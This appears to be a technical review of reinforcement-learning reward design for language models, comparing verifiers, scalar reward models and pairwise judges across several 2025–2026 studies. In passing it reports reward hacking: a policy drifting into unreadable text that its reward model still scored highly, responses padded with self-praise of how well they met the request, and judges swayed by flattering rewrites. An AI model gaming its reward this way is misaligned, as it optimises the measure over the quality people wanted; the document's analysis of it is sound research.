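The most useful experiment on this conflict used an ordinary scalar reward model. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 prompts per run, without a KL penalty. They varied the prompts (competition maths problems or open-ended chat requests) and the source of reward (a verifier or a reward model). In the run that used both sources, they divided the reward-model scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale.

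The table shows accuracy on two maths tests, MATH500 and the harder AIME, and win rates on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) and an earlier version of ArenaHard. All figures are percentages.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths with verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat with reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
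| Half maths, half chat, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Half maths with verifier, half chat with reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Maths with verifier, then chat with reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat with reward model, then maths with verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

The run with both rewards did as well on maths as the verifier-only run, although it used half as many maths problems. Its AlpacaEval result was well below that of the chat-only run, but it also used half as many chat prompts. Yin and colleagues trained another policy on 3,000 chat prompts alone, which, judging by their batch sizes, gave about as many chat responses as the mixed run. That policy reached 46.4%, compared with 46.5% for the mixed run. Adding verifier-scored maths therefore doesn't seem to have lowered the policy's AlpacaEval result.

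Dividing the scores by a constant was enough for this run to succeed with an unbounded scalar reward model. Yin and colleagues report no mixed run with the original scores, so the experiment can't show whether the division was necessary. Such a run would have directly tested whether a difference in scale destabilises training.

The division also complicates one of their conclusions. They attribute the drop in AlpacaEval from 54.0% to 46.5% between the two half-and-half runs to using a verifier for the maths, but they divided the chat scores by 20 only in the run with the verifier. If those scores had a standard deviation of 5 before the division, they had one of 0.25 afterwards, compared with 0.5 for the verifier's scores, so chat supplied only a fifth of the total variance. The lower result could come from the smaller chat rewards, the verifier, or both.

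The two-stage runs help separate the effect of reward scale from the effect of the direction in which each task moves the policy, because each batch contained only one kind of reward. AlpacaEval still fell from 61.2% to 52.2% when verifier-scored maths followed chat training, but only to 60.4% when the second stage used questions from many subjects. Some of the interference therefore depends on what the policy learns from the tasks, and a bounded reward would not remove it.

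Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, measured the directions of the gradients themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 with GRPO on maths, code, question answering and creative writing. The writing judge compared each response with a reference and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1, so every task had a bounded reward. In a run that mixed equal amounts of all four, they periodically computed each task's gradient and the cosine of the angle between each pair:

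$$\cos(g_M, g_Q) = \frac{g_M \cdot g_Q}{\lVert g_M\rVert\,\lVert g_Q\rVert}$$

The cosine between two tasks' gradients is 1 when they pull the weights in the same direction, −1 when they pull in opposite directions, and 0 when they are at right angles. For maths and question answering, the cosine stayed close to 0 throughout training. The gradients consistently conflicted in some parts of the network and consistently agreed in others, but these effects largely cancelled out in the total.

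Ding and colleagues also trained a policy on the four tasks in sequence. Maths accuracy was 66.5% after the maths stage, 59.9% after question answering and 57.7% after creative writing. About three-quarters of the loss came from question answering, which has reference answers, as maths does. Creative writing, the only task without reference answers, caused a much smaller loss, although the order of the stages may partly explain both losses.

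They suggest that the reason may lie in which neurons each task uses. They compared the most active 10% of neurons in each layer across tasks, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The overlap was 0.52 between maths and question answering, but only 0.26 to 0.30 between creative writing and each of the other tasks. A short return to maths training raised accuracy to 66.0%, so the policy had not permanently lost the skill.

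These measurements weaken the idea that mixing verifiable with non-verifiable tasks is the main source of interference. They don't rule out a conflict in scale, because a cosine doesn't depend on the lengths of the gradients. A writing gradient could be six times as long as the maths gradient and still have a cosine of 0 with it. Testing the Seed team's explanation would also require measuring those lengths under both a scalar reward model and a pairwise judge.

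*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) reports large changes in a scalar reward model's scores as policies trained on OpenMath, a collection of maths problems that the paper divides into verifiable and non-verifiable ones. On the non-verifiable problems, the average reward-model score rose from below 5 to above 30 in the first 100 steps and peaked above 40 by step 150. By comparison, a verifier's average score can rise by at most 1 over the whole of training.

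Dividing by a constant such as 20 would reduce that 25-point increase to 1.25, which is still more than the verifier's full range. A value model also has to keep up with the rising average. If its predictions lag by ten steps while the average rises by a quarter of a point per step, the advantage of every response to these problems will be 2.5 points too high. The whole distribution can shift this way without any outliers, so a histogram from a single step could look normal.

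Mixing the two kinds of reward can still work. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) combined binary verifier rewards and scalar reward-model scores in every training step. On the non-verifiable tasks, online and semi-online versions of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) gave the best results, with GRPO close behind. DPO uses the scores only to pick the better and worse response in each pair, so their scale doesn't affect the size of its updates. GRPO also removes the scale, but in a different way.

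### Group normalisation removes most of the difference in scale

GRPO normalises rewards within each group, so dividing all the writing scores by 20 does not change the advantages. The mean squared advantage is 1 for both story groups and maths groups, whatever the original reward scales, as long as the rewards in each group are not all equal. In the batch that is half writing and half maths, writing supplies half of the total squared advantage under both raw scores and win probabilities.

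A sigmoid is nonlinear, so it can still change the advantages within a group. Suppose the policy writes eight stories whose scores, after subtracting the reference score, are 0.2, −0.4, 0.1, 0.5, −0.1, 0.3, −0.6 and 9.0.

| | Outlier's advantage | Lowest and highest of the other seven | Spread of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 2.63 | −0.58 and −0.21 | 0.37 |
| Win probabilities | 2.36 | −1.13 and 0.32 | 1.45 |

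The sigmoid reduces the outlier's advantage by only a tenth. Group normalisation already limits that advantage, because no advantage in a group of $G$ responses can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for eight responses. Raising the last score from 9 to 9,000 would increase its advantage only from 2.63 to 2.65.

Under GRPO, a sigmoid helps mainly by preserving the differences between ordinary responses, in this case the seven ordinary stories. With raw scores, the outlier accounts for nearly all of the standard deviation, so the other seven stories get almost identical advantages. Those advantages are all negative, so the policy learns to avoid even the best of the seven. With win probabilities, the differences between the seven are four times as large, and the two best have positive advantages.

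Verifiers also produce large advantages whenever a problem is hard. If one of 16 maths answers is right, its reward is 1, the group mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242. The right answer gets an advantage of about 3.9, the highest possible in a group of that size, and each wrong answer gets −0.26. Developers welcome such groups because a rare correct solution is worth learning from. An outlier in writing is harmful because the judge may be wrong about it, not because of the size of its advantage alone.

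GRPO also creates an imbalance because groups with equal rewards have zero advantage. If the policy writes eight answers to each maths problem and each answer is right 90% of the time, 43% of the maths groups contribute nothing. A judge that returns finely graded probabilities almost never gives eight answers the same reward, so nearly every writing group contributes. Writing then supplies 64% of the squared advantages instead of half, and bounding its rewards doesn't change that. The Seed team's recipe avoids the problem by dropping prompts on which the policy is always right or always wrong.

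### Preference as Reward under three algorithms

Experiments on PAR, which applies a sigmoid to the difference between a response's score and a reference score, suggest how much of the method's benefit remains under group normalisation. Fu and colleagues compared PAR with raw scores on a dataset of conversations, using four models and three reinforcement-learning algorithms. Under PPO, training on raw scores collapsed for two of the four models. Under A2C, which also uses a value model, it collapsed for a different pair. No run collapsed under GRPO, which normalises scores within each group of responses.

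The table gives win rates against the starting model, with GPT-5-nano as the judge, where Fu and colleagues state them.

| Model | A2C, raw scores | A2C, PAR | GRPO, raw scores | GRPO, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | collapsed to 40% | about 74% | stable | stable |
| Gemma2-9B | collapsed from about 50% to 0% | no collapse, modest gain | slight late decline | slight late decline |
| Llama3.1-8B | stable | stable | fell from 68% to 52% | ended near 62% |
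| Qwen3-4B-Base | stable, little gain | stable, little gain | about 84% | about 81% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that PAR helps mainly by stabilising the value model, which GRPO doesn't have. Most of the table fits this, except for Llama3.1-8B, where PAR made no clear difference under A2C but improved the policy by about 10 points under GRPO. If that difference isn't due to chance, some of PAR's benefit must come from something other than stabilising the value model. One possibility is the effect on ordinary responses in the example of eight stories.

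Besides lacking a value model, GRPO differs from the other algorithms in two ways that could each explain why PAR helps less. It restores the scale of the rewards, which undoes the flattening that slows the policy once it is far ahead of the reference. It also usually keeps the KL penalty outside the normalised reward, so compressing the scores no longer makes the penalty relatively stronger. The learning rates differed as well. For Llama3.1-8B, the policy's learning rate was 20 times as high under GRPO as under A2C, which may be why raw scores led to reward hacking under GRPO but not under A2C.

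None of these runs included verifiable tasks, so they test bounded rewards but not mixed training. They still suggest that the Seed team's explanation depends on the algorithm. It is most plausible for a PPO-type recipe like the one in *Seed1.5-Thinking*, where reward scale and the value model both matter. Under GRPO, a pairwise judge would have to help mainly by ranking responses better or by keeping ordinary responses distinguishable.

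### Other ways to reduce the conflict

*Seed1.5-Thinking* also uses a second method for reducing interference, Online Data Distribution Adaptation, which adjusts the mixture of prompts during training to suit the policy's current needs. The method is meant to address unequal difficulty and exposure to reward hacking. The paper gives no formula for the adjustment and reports no run without it, so the method could account for some of the stability that the paper credits to the reward model.

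Changing the mixture is a clumsy way to correct a difference in scale. If story scores have a standard deviation of 3 and maths scores have one of 0.5, a batch would need 36 maths problems for every story before the two tasks contributed equally to the variance. Dividing the story scores by 6 has the same effect without reducing the share of stories in the batch.

*StructVRM* trains on both general prompts, which a reward model scores, and verifiable prompts, with a separate KL penalty for each. The coefficient is 0.00001 for general prompts, to prevent reward hacking, and zero for verifiable ones, so that the policy can explore more freely. This assumes that the reward model is easier to exploit than the verifier, which seems reasonable. But even a KL divergence of 1,000 would lower a response's reward by only 0.01, and Fu and colleagues used a coefficient 500 times as large in their main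 experiment. *StructVRM* doesn't test the coefficients separately, so their effect is unknown. Separate coefficients also don't change the relative size of the rewards from the reward model and the verifier.

To train Step 3.5 Flash, StepFun scores reasoning tasks with verifiers and human-preference tasks with the pairwise judge. Each round of generation includes equal numbers of responses to the two types of task, plus a quarter as many responses to tool-use prompts. Keeping the rewards separate lets StepFun design each one for its own task, but both update the same weights. Separation can't stop the rewards from pushing those weights in conflicting directions, and it prevents a conflict in scale only because the judge's win rates happen to be bounded.

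StepFun separates the tasks more thoroughly at another stage, by training expert models for particular domains and then combining what they have learned in a single general model. It argues that training one generalist directly on everything often weakens its specialised skills. While the experts train, a batch doesn't have to mix rewards from different domains.

StepFun also attributes instability to causes unrelated to how a judge scores stories. The software that generates responses computes slightly different probabilities from the software that updates the weights, and the differences build up over a long response. In a test of about 5,000 steps, discarding the tokens and responses with the largest mismatch made the size of the policy's gradients much less noisy than under PPO. In the report on its smaller image-processing model, StepFun says that replacing simple answer matching with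 a model-based verifier significantly improved stability. A team that changes its verifier, training software and writing judge at about the same time could easily credit the wrong change for an improvement.

Normalising each reward separately is the most direct way to correct a difference in scale, but it matters only when one response has several rewards. In an ordinary mixed batch, each prompt has one kind of reward, and GRPO already normalises each prompt's group separately. The Seed team also had data that combined verifier and reward-model scores. Separate normalisation matters there because, as *Decomposer* (2026) points out, if the algorithm adds the rewards before normalising, the one with the higher variance can dominate even when the developers meant both to count.

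*GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward within the group before adding them, whereas GRPO adds them first. It then normalises the result across the batch. In one of its examples, which has two responses, GRPO gives the same pair of advantages whether the total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. *GDPO* gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second, because in the second case the better response scores higher on both rewards instead of just one.

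Four answers to a maths problem show how the choice affects training that combines a verifier with a reward model that judges writing. The verifier accepts answers A and C, while the reward model scores B and D higher for style. The win probabilities in the last column are calculated against a reference with a score of 3.

| Answer | Verifier | Reward-model score | Advantage after adding raw rewards | Sum after normalising each reward | Verifier plus win probability |
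|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −0.22 | 0.63 | 1.27 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 0.65 | −0.27 | 0.88 |
| C | 1 | −1 | −1.53 | −0.46 | 1.02 |
| D | 0 | 6 | 1.09 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Adding the raw rewards trains the policy to prefer the two wrong answers. Normalising each reward first ranks A highest, but D still ranks above C because its style is much better. Adding a win probability to the verifier's reward ranks both right answers above both wrong ones. With this method, a right answer can never rank below a wrong one, because a right answer gets at least 1 and a wrong answer gets at most 1. A bounded judge has this practical benefit even without outliers, and group normalisation preserves it by keeping the order of the rewards.

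*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar guarantee by multiplying the rewards. It trains a second model, the discriminator, to estimate the probability that a person wrote a given response. The policy's reward is that probability if the verifier accepts the response and zero otherwise. The method requires the second reward to be bounded, since an unbounded one could make the policy's gradients too noisy. The second reward must also be positive, because if a right answer could earn −2 for its style, the policy would earn more by answering wrongly and getting 0.

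Damani and colleagues tested the multiplied reward on 500 faulty programs. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the corrections stayed about as small as the ones people make. A policy trained with the verifier alone also became more accurate, but it tended to rewrite the whole program. The multiplied reward let the policy learn correctness and style together without either outweighing the other. But it needs something for the verifier to check, so a developer can't use it to balance maths problems against stories that have no right answer.

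## Experiments on creative writing, summarisation and general tasks

The most direct test of a pairwise generative judge would be to train two policies that differ only in whether their judge compares responses or scores them one at a time. In most of the experiments on general tasks and creative writing, the two policies also differed in other ways, such as the training algorithm or the accuracy of the judge.

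### General tasks with a 70-billion-parameter policy

Xu and colleagues' pairwise judge was modestly more accurate than their scalar reward model, with 69.5% against 65.8% on familiar pairs and 74.4% against 70.9% on unfamiliar ones. It had almost no lead on RewardBench, which they consider fairly easy.

Part of this lead comes from running the pairwise judge twice, once in each order, and averaging the results. A single run in either order was only about 2.5 points better than the scalar model on familiar pairs and, on average, 1.6 points better on unfamiliar ones. Averaging the two orders accounted for a third of the lead on familiar pairs and more than half on unfamiliar ones. Averaging two separately trained scalar models might have produced a similar gain.

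Xu and colleagues then trained two policies from an in-house 70-billion-parameter model, one using standard PPO with the scalar model and the other using their modified PPO with the pairwise judge's win probabilities. The first seven rows below come from an internal test, and the last eight are public benchmarks.

| Test | Standard PPO | Pairwise PPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and planning | 48.7 | 51.1 | +2.4 |
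| Instruction following | 47.4 | 49.1 | +1.7 |
| Science and mathematics | 59.2 | 58.8 | −0.4 |
| Coding | 63.4 | 64.2 | +0.8 |
| Knowledge | 43.3 | 44.2 | +0.9 |
| Basic language tasks | 45.2 | 48.2 | +3.0 |
| Long text | 70.6 | 73.1 | +2.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 74.1 | 74.9 | +0.8 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 88.3 | 88.4 | +0.1 |
| KOR-Bench (reasoning from unfamiliar rules) | 50.2 | 54.2 | +4.0 |
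| BBH (varied reasoning) | 90.5 | 90.0 | −0.5 |
| MATH | 82.5 | 82.9 | +0.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 47.4 | 45.9 | −1.5 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 84.3 | 86.7 | +2.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 52.1 | 55.1 | +3.0 |

The overall internal score rose from 50.9 to 52.3. Most individual changes are small enough to be chance. For example, a score near 50% on a 500-question test has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Coding improved on the internal test but got worse on LiveCodeBench, which suggests that differences of about a point mean little here. The rise in 12 of the 15 scores is stronger evidence of improvement, but Xu and colleagues report one result per method, and a single lucky training run would raise many scores together.

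Pairwise PPO differs from the pointwise control in this experiment in several ways. It adds a reference response, turns the reward into a probability, and gives the reference to the value model. In tests on a smaller model, policies whose value model received the reference scored 2 to 3 points higher on most tasks, which is more than the whole improvement in this experiment.

The KL penalty is another possible confound. Xu and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.001 because they found that the policy could move far from its starting point under the pairwise judge without reward hacking. If the scalar run used the same coefficient, its penalty was weaker relative to the reward. It would be 15 times weaker if the scores had a standard deviation of 3 and the win probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.2. A scalar run with a stronger penalty, or with PAR's sigmoid, would have been a harder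 baseline to beat.

They attribute the gains in instruction following and language tasks to more accurate judging, and the judges' accuracy gives this some support. For the gains in reasoning, they argue that comparison with a reference stops the policy from over-optimising details that don't affect performance. That explanation would need evidence of reward hacking in the scalar run, such as a reward that kept rising while quality fell, and they don't report any. They also don't report how the rewards were distributed in either run, so the results can't be traced to outlier scores.

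The experiment also leaves out two conditions that matter for the Seed1.5-Thinking claim. None of the 15 scores is for creative writing, and each run takes its rewards only from a reward model, so neither policy was trained on verifier scores at the same time.

### A less accurate judge that trained a better writer

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia and colleagues trained a better policy with a pairwise judge than with a scalar reward model, even though the pairwise judge was less accurate. This suggests that pairwise judges do not work only because they judge better. The pairwise judge was right on 57.5% of 1,036 pairs of essays, workplace texts and literary writing, while the scalar model was right on 64.7%. On 831 pairs of everyday messages and social-media posts, the figures were 54.8% and 62.8%.

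They expected this gap because the scalar model was trained on about 20 times as many comparisons. A majority vote over eight critiques raised the pairwise judge's scores to 59.2% and 57.6%, still well behind the scalar model.

Jia and colleagues trained policies with each judge from two starting points, a pretrained model and an in-house model already fine-tuned to reason and write. They used the scalar model's rewards with GRPO and the pairwise judge's rewards with BRPO, which compares each response with a random one from the same group.

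| Policy | WritingBench (out of 10) | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| … trained with the scalar model and GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| … trained with the pairwise judge and BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| … trained with the scalar model and GRPO | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| … trained with the pairwise judge and BRPO (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

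The scalar-trained policy does better on WritingBench, a public benchmark, from both starting points, while the pairwise-trained policy does better on the in-house test. Jia and colleagues discount one scalar-trained policy's WritingBench score of 8.87 because that policy had begun to write largely unreadable text early in training. This is a good reason to distrust WritingBench, but they don't suggest that the other scalar-trained policy, which scored 8.77, had the same problem.

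The in-house test is also weak in that its scores came from a scalar model, trained on human comparisons of earlier responses to the same 211 requests. Jia and colleagues say these scores correlate strongly with human judgement. At least the choice of scorer doesn't obviously favour their method, since a scalar scorer seems more likely to share the blind spots of a scalar reward model than those of a pairwise judge.

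Such scores have no natural unit. If the scorer follows the Bradley-Terry model, Writing-Zero's lead of 1.01 points over its scalar-trained counterpart corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons, and Writing-R1's lead of 0.24 points corresponds to about 56%.

People compared only the fine-tuned versions. On 166 requests, they preferred Writing-R1 in 28 cases and the scalar-trained policy in 18, and rated the other 120 as ties. With ties excluded, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance nearly one time in five, so the result is compatible with no difference. The same kind of comparison showed an improvement over the fine-tuned starting model, with 47 wins, 106 ties and 13 losses. The evidence for the pairwise method's large advantage therefore comes from the policies that started from the pretrained model, for which Jia and colleagues report no human comparison.

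The Writing-Zero paper measured one form of reward hacking in those policies. Reward models often favour a response that ends by explaining how well it meets the request. The scalar-trained policy's responses averaged 1,872 units, of which 417 (22%) were such explanation, though the paper doesn't specify the unit. Writing-Zero's averaged 1,292 units, of which 58 (4%) were explanation. This share was also lower than the 10% for the fine-tuned model trained with neither judge.

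The judge and the algorithm changed together, so either could be responsible. The scalar model could also have supplied BRPO's rewards of 1 and −1, because comparing its scores for two responses produces a winner. A run with BRPO and the scalar model would have changed only the judge. Without that run, it remains possible that a more accurate scalar model combined with BRPO would have trained the best policy.

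The gibberish probably arose because the scalar reward model consistently gave higher scores to a kind of text that people would reject. Very large rewards are an unlikely explanation, since the scalar-trained policy was trained with GRPO, whose normalisation prevents any one response from getting an enormous advantage.

### Why accuracy alone can mislead

A derivation by Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, suggests how a judge could have a lower accuracy and still be a better teacher. Suppose each response's reward is its chance of beating another response from the same policy. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in true quality between two responses, and $q$ the probability that the judge prefers the better one. For a small update of strength $\beta$, under an idealised version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the policy's average quality rises by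 approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\,|\Delta|\,\big(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big]$$

Ordinary accuracy counts every pair equally, but this formula weights each pair by how much the two responses differ in quality, so mistakes count more when the difference is larger.

Suppose half the pairs differ by 0.1 in quality and half by 0.5. One judge is right on 80% of the close pairs but 50% of the pairs that differ by 0.5, so its accuracy is 65%. A second judge is right on 45% of the close pairs and 70% of the others, so its accuracy is 57.5%. The expectation in the formula is 0.015 for the first judge and 0.048 for the second. The less accurate judge would therefore improve the policy about three times as fast.

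The scalar model in *Writing-Zero* may have resembled the first judge. A model that ranks ordinary stories well but gives gibberish a high score makes few mistakes on a test set of ordinary stories. Reinforcement learning against that model then leads to gibberish, because gibberish earns a high reward. This is a guess, since Jia and colleagues don't break down accuracy by the size of the quality difference, but it suggests that accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is a poor basis for choosing between two judges.

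### Keeping the algorithm fixed

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) come closer to changing only the judge in *Rewarding Creativity*, a study of storytelling. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model to continue a story from character profiles, the plot so far and an outline. Their pairwise judge reasons about qualities such as coherence and originality before it picks the better continuation. As in *Writing-Zero*, each response earns 1 if it beats a random response from its group and −1 if it doesn't.

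They also gave more weight to losing responses that the policy had written with high certainty and to winning responses that it had written with low certainty. To test the judge, they kept this weighting and the same optimiser but replaced the pairwise judge with a scalar Bradley-Terry model. The policy trained with the pairwise judge won 62.7% of head-to-head comparisons against the one trained with the scalar model. The full method also won 58.9% against a version that weighted all rewards equally, so the weighting mattered almost as much as the judge.

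Li and colleagues conclude that the pairwise judge's written reasoning helps the policy beyond what its accuracy would predict. Their experiment can't support this, because the two judges differed so much in accuracy. On 500 pairs labelled by professional screenwriters, the pairwise judge was right 68.3% of the time and the scalar model 54.1%. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of 2.2 points, so the scalar model was only slightly better than guessing. A policy trained with almost any competent judge should beat one trained with that model.

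The more accurate pairwise judge both reasoned and read the two responses together, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of those either. Li and colleagues could have made a fairer comparison with their smallest pairwise judge, which was right 58.2% of the time before reinforcement learning. If a policy trained with that judge had also clearly beaten the scalar-trained policy, accuracy would have been a less convincing explanation for the result.

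The description of the control also leaves unclear how the scalar model's scores were used in training. The adjustment depends on whether a response won or lost. If the scalar model's scores also decided wins and losses against a random response, both policies learned from bounded rewards, and outliers did not cause the difference between them.

### Scoring criteria alone or in pairs

*Rubric Curriculum RL* contains the most informative controlled comparison on creative writing. Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. The judge applied a rubric of 13 criteria, from following the prompt to originality. They separately varied whether the judge scored stories one at a time or in pairs, and whether it used the whole rubric from the start or was given another criterion every 100 steps.

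In the pairwise version, the policy wrote eight stories for each prompt, and the judge compared every pair of stories on each active criterion. A story's reward for a criterion was the share of the other seven that it beat. When a new criterion entered the curriculum, it received half the total weight, and the older ones shared the rest.

The table gives the four combinations. FictionBench and Creative Writing v3 compare pairs of stories. Win rates are against the starting model, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. Elo ratings are computed from comparisons between models, with the starting model set at 1,000. The LechMazur benchmark scores stories individually, and the starting model scored 77.0.

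| Judging | Criteria | FictionBench wins | Creative Writing v3 wins | Creative Writing v3 Elo | LechMazur score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | all at once | 57.5% | 61.1% | 1,210 | 80.3 |
| In pairs | all at once | 69.6% | 68.2% | 1,195 | 82.0 |
| One at a time | added gradually | 55.7% | 61.4% | 1,357 | 79.6 |
| In pairs | added gradually | 73.9% | 69.3% | 1,577 | 80.9 |

On FictionBench, pairwise judging beat individual scoring by 12.1 points with the whole rubric and by 18.2 points with the curriculum. The curriculum added only 4.3 points to pairwise judging and nothing to individual scoring. Pairwise judging also did better on the other win rate and on LechMazur. Individual scoring was ahead only on Elo with the whole rubric, by 15 points.

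FictionBench uses only 20 prompts, with two stories from each model per prompt. Each win rate is based on 280 verdicts, but these cover just 40 pairs of stories, judged seven times each, so the standard error could be as high as 7 points. Three runs that added the criteria in random orders had win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, a spread of similar size. The curriculum's 4.3-point gain could therefore be chance. The effect of pairwise judging is more credible because it is larger and appears on two other tests.

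To make the comparison with the main baseline, individual scoring with the whole rubric, fair, Motwani and colleagues tried nine learning rates for it and only two for their own method. Averaged over five random seeds, the baseline levelled off at a win rate of 55% to 65%, while the full method reached about 75%.

The result is especially relevant to the outlier explanation because pairwise judging helped even though both kinds of reward lay between 0 and 1, so neither judge could produce an extreme score. Individual scores had nearly the opposite problem to outliers, as the average reward climbed almost to its maximum while the win rate stopped improving. Once most stories score close to 1, the policy has little difference between them to learn from. A pairwise judge has to prefer one of the two stories, so the average reward in a group stays at 0.5 however good the stories become.

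However, as in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, the pairwise reward differed from the individual score both in comparing responses and in averaging more judgements, with seven verdicts per criterion instead of one.

A KL penalty had a larger effect than the change of judge. Adding one to the full method reduced its FictionBench win rate from 73.9% to 50.5%, which is no better than the starting model. The policy apparently had to move a long way from that model to improve. This makes it more important to compare judges at the same penalty strength. The experiment on the 70-billion-parameter model may not have done so.

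On Creative Writing v3, Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained policy's stories to the starting model's 59.2% of the time. But when it scored stories individually against a rubric, it gave the trained policy 40.0 out of 100 and the starting model 40.8. A policy that learns to win comparisons may therefore look better in an evaluation that also uses comparisons.

Human judgement supports the overall improvement. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the trained policy and one from the starting model, and preferred the trained policy's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. This preference reflects the combined effect of pairwise judging, the curriculum and reinforcement learning. No human evaluation compared policies trained with the two kinds of judge.

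### Where individual scores work nearly as well

Motwani and colleagues repeated the experiment on HealthBench, a benchmark of conversations about health, with 13 general criteria in place of the storytelling ones. With the curriculum, individual scores improved the starting model's result by 13.4% and pairwise judging by 14.6%. On a subset whose criteria several medical professionals had validated, the improvements were 23.9% and 25.4%. Pairwise judging added only 1.2 to 1.5 points, while the curriculum helped much more than it had in creative writing.

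They attribute the difference to the criteria. A judge can reliably score a single answer on whether it lists the side effects of a treatment, because that is close to a yes-or-no question. Whether a story has a clear plot is a matter of degree, so it helps the judge to compare the story with another one. The explanation is plausible, although the two experiments also differed in their prompts and in how quickly they introduced new criteria.

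Model size also mattered. The trained policies won 54.6% of comparisons against their starting models at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion. Each policy learned from a copy of its own starting model acting as judge, so a small model was a weaker writer with a weaker judge, and pairwise judging still depends on the judge's ability to tell good writing from bad.

### The case for comparison in *UniCreative*

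In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give more general reasons for pairwise judging. They argue that individual scores lack a common scale, and that relative judgements come more naturally to people and vary less with the difficulty of the prompt. They also expect comparison to reduce reward hacking, such as a preference for long-winded responses.

Their judge writes criteria from the request alone, then picks the better of two responses. The largest version agreed with 80.7% of the labels on LitBench, a collection of story comparisons, compared with about 78% for the best conventional reward models. The paper is inconsistent about whether the labels came from people or from other language models. Xu and colleagues found a similar advantage of a few points.

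The training method doesn't test all of these arguments. It uses GRPO, which already removes differences in difficulty between prompts. It also penalises texts that are meant to be short if they run too long, and texts that are meant to be long if they end too early. The first penalty would be unnecessary if comparison were enough to prevent long-windedness.

The penalties for planning and length can outweigh the judge's verdict. A response scores 2 if it beats a random response from its group and −2 if it loses. The penalty is 5 points for writing a plan before a short text or failing to write one before a long text, and up to 5 more for length. Before any length penalty, a long story that wins without a plan therefore scores −3, which is lower than the −2 for one that loses with a plan.

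Policies trained this way improved considerably. The 8-billion-parameter version went from 77.1 to 82.4 on WritingBench, and the share of its short greetings that an automatic evaluation rated excellent rose from 68.0% to 93.6%. These gains show that the method works as a whole, but not how much comparison contributed, because the main results include no policy trained on individual scores. The penalties could explain much of the improvement on greetings, because they taught the policy to write short texts without planning them first. WritingBench also gave 8.87 out of 10 to the policy in *Writing-Zero* that produced unreadable text.

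### Evidence on summarisation

The human preference data behind the Seed1.5-Thinking judge consisted largely of creative writing and summarisation, but the experiments above don't isolate the effect of a pairwise generative judge on summaries. The nearest evidence is that the 70-billion-parameter policy improved from 45.2 to 48.2 on basic language tasks and from 70.6 to 73.1 on long text. Those tasks may include summarisation, but Xu and colleagues don't list the tasks or score summarisation separately.

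The long-text result is also hard to interpret. Training prompts and responses were at most about 2,000 tokens each, so training included no long documents. If the improvement is real, it must have carried over from shorter tasks.

Scoring summaries relative to a reference predates pairwise generative judges. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) shifted their scalar reward model's outputs so that the human-written reference summaries of Reddit posts scored 0 on average. The shift was the same for every post, so it couldn't correct for differences in the general level of scores between posts, and it didn't limit how high or low a score could go.

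The contrast between stories and health conversations suggests that pairwise judging might improve a summary's selection of details more than its factual accuracy. A judge can check faithfulness one summary at a time, much like the criteria in HealthBench. Judging which details to keep is closer to applying the criteria for stories, and comparison with a second summary could reveal what the first left out. An experiment would need to count factual errors separately from overall preference to detect this difference.

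## Errors that comparison keeps or adds

*Seed1.5-Thinking* says a second reason for judging responses in pairs is that direct comparison avoids "excessive focus on irrelevant details". But two studies of language-model judges found that reading responses side by side can make superficial details count for more.

### Details that cancel and details that stand out

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions, and recorded which answer each of four open models preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more learned or more flattering, without changing its facts. The rewrites reversed about 35% of the verdicts when the judges compared answers in pairs, but only 9% when the same judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. The judges saw every pair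 in both orders, so a simple preference for one position can't explain the difference.

A reversed verdict may correct an earlier mistake, so Tripathi and colleagues ran a second test on 400 prompts, each with three formatting instructions that a program can check. When both answers followed all the instructions and differed only in style, individual scores were equal in 85% to 93% of cases. The pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties. When the worse answer broke one or two instructions but sounded assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, while the accuracy of individual scoring hardly changed.

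Some of that robustness may come from the coarse scale. With only seven possible scores, a judge often gives the same score to two answers that differ slightly in tone or quality.

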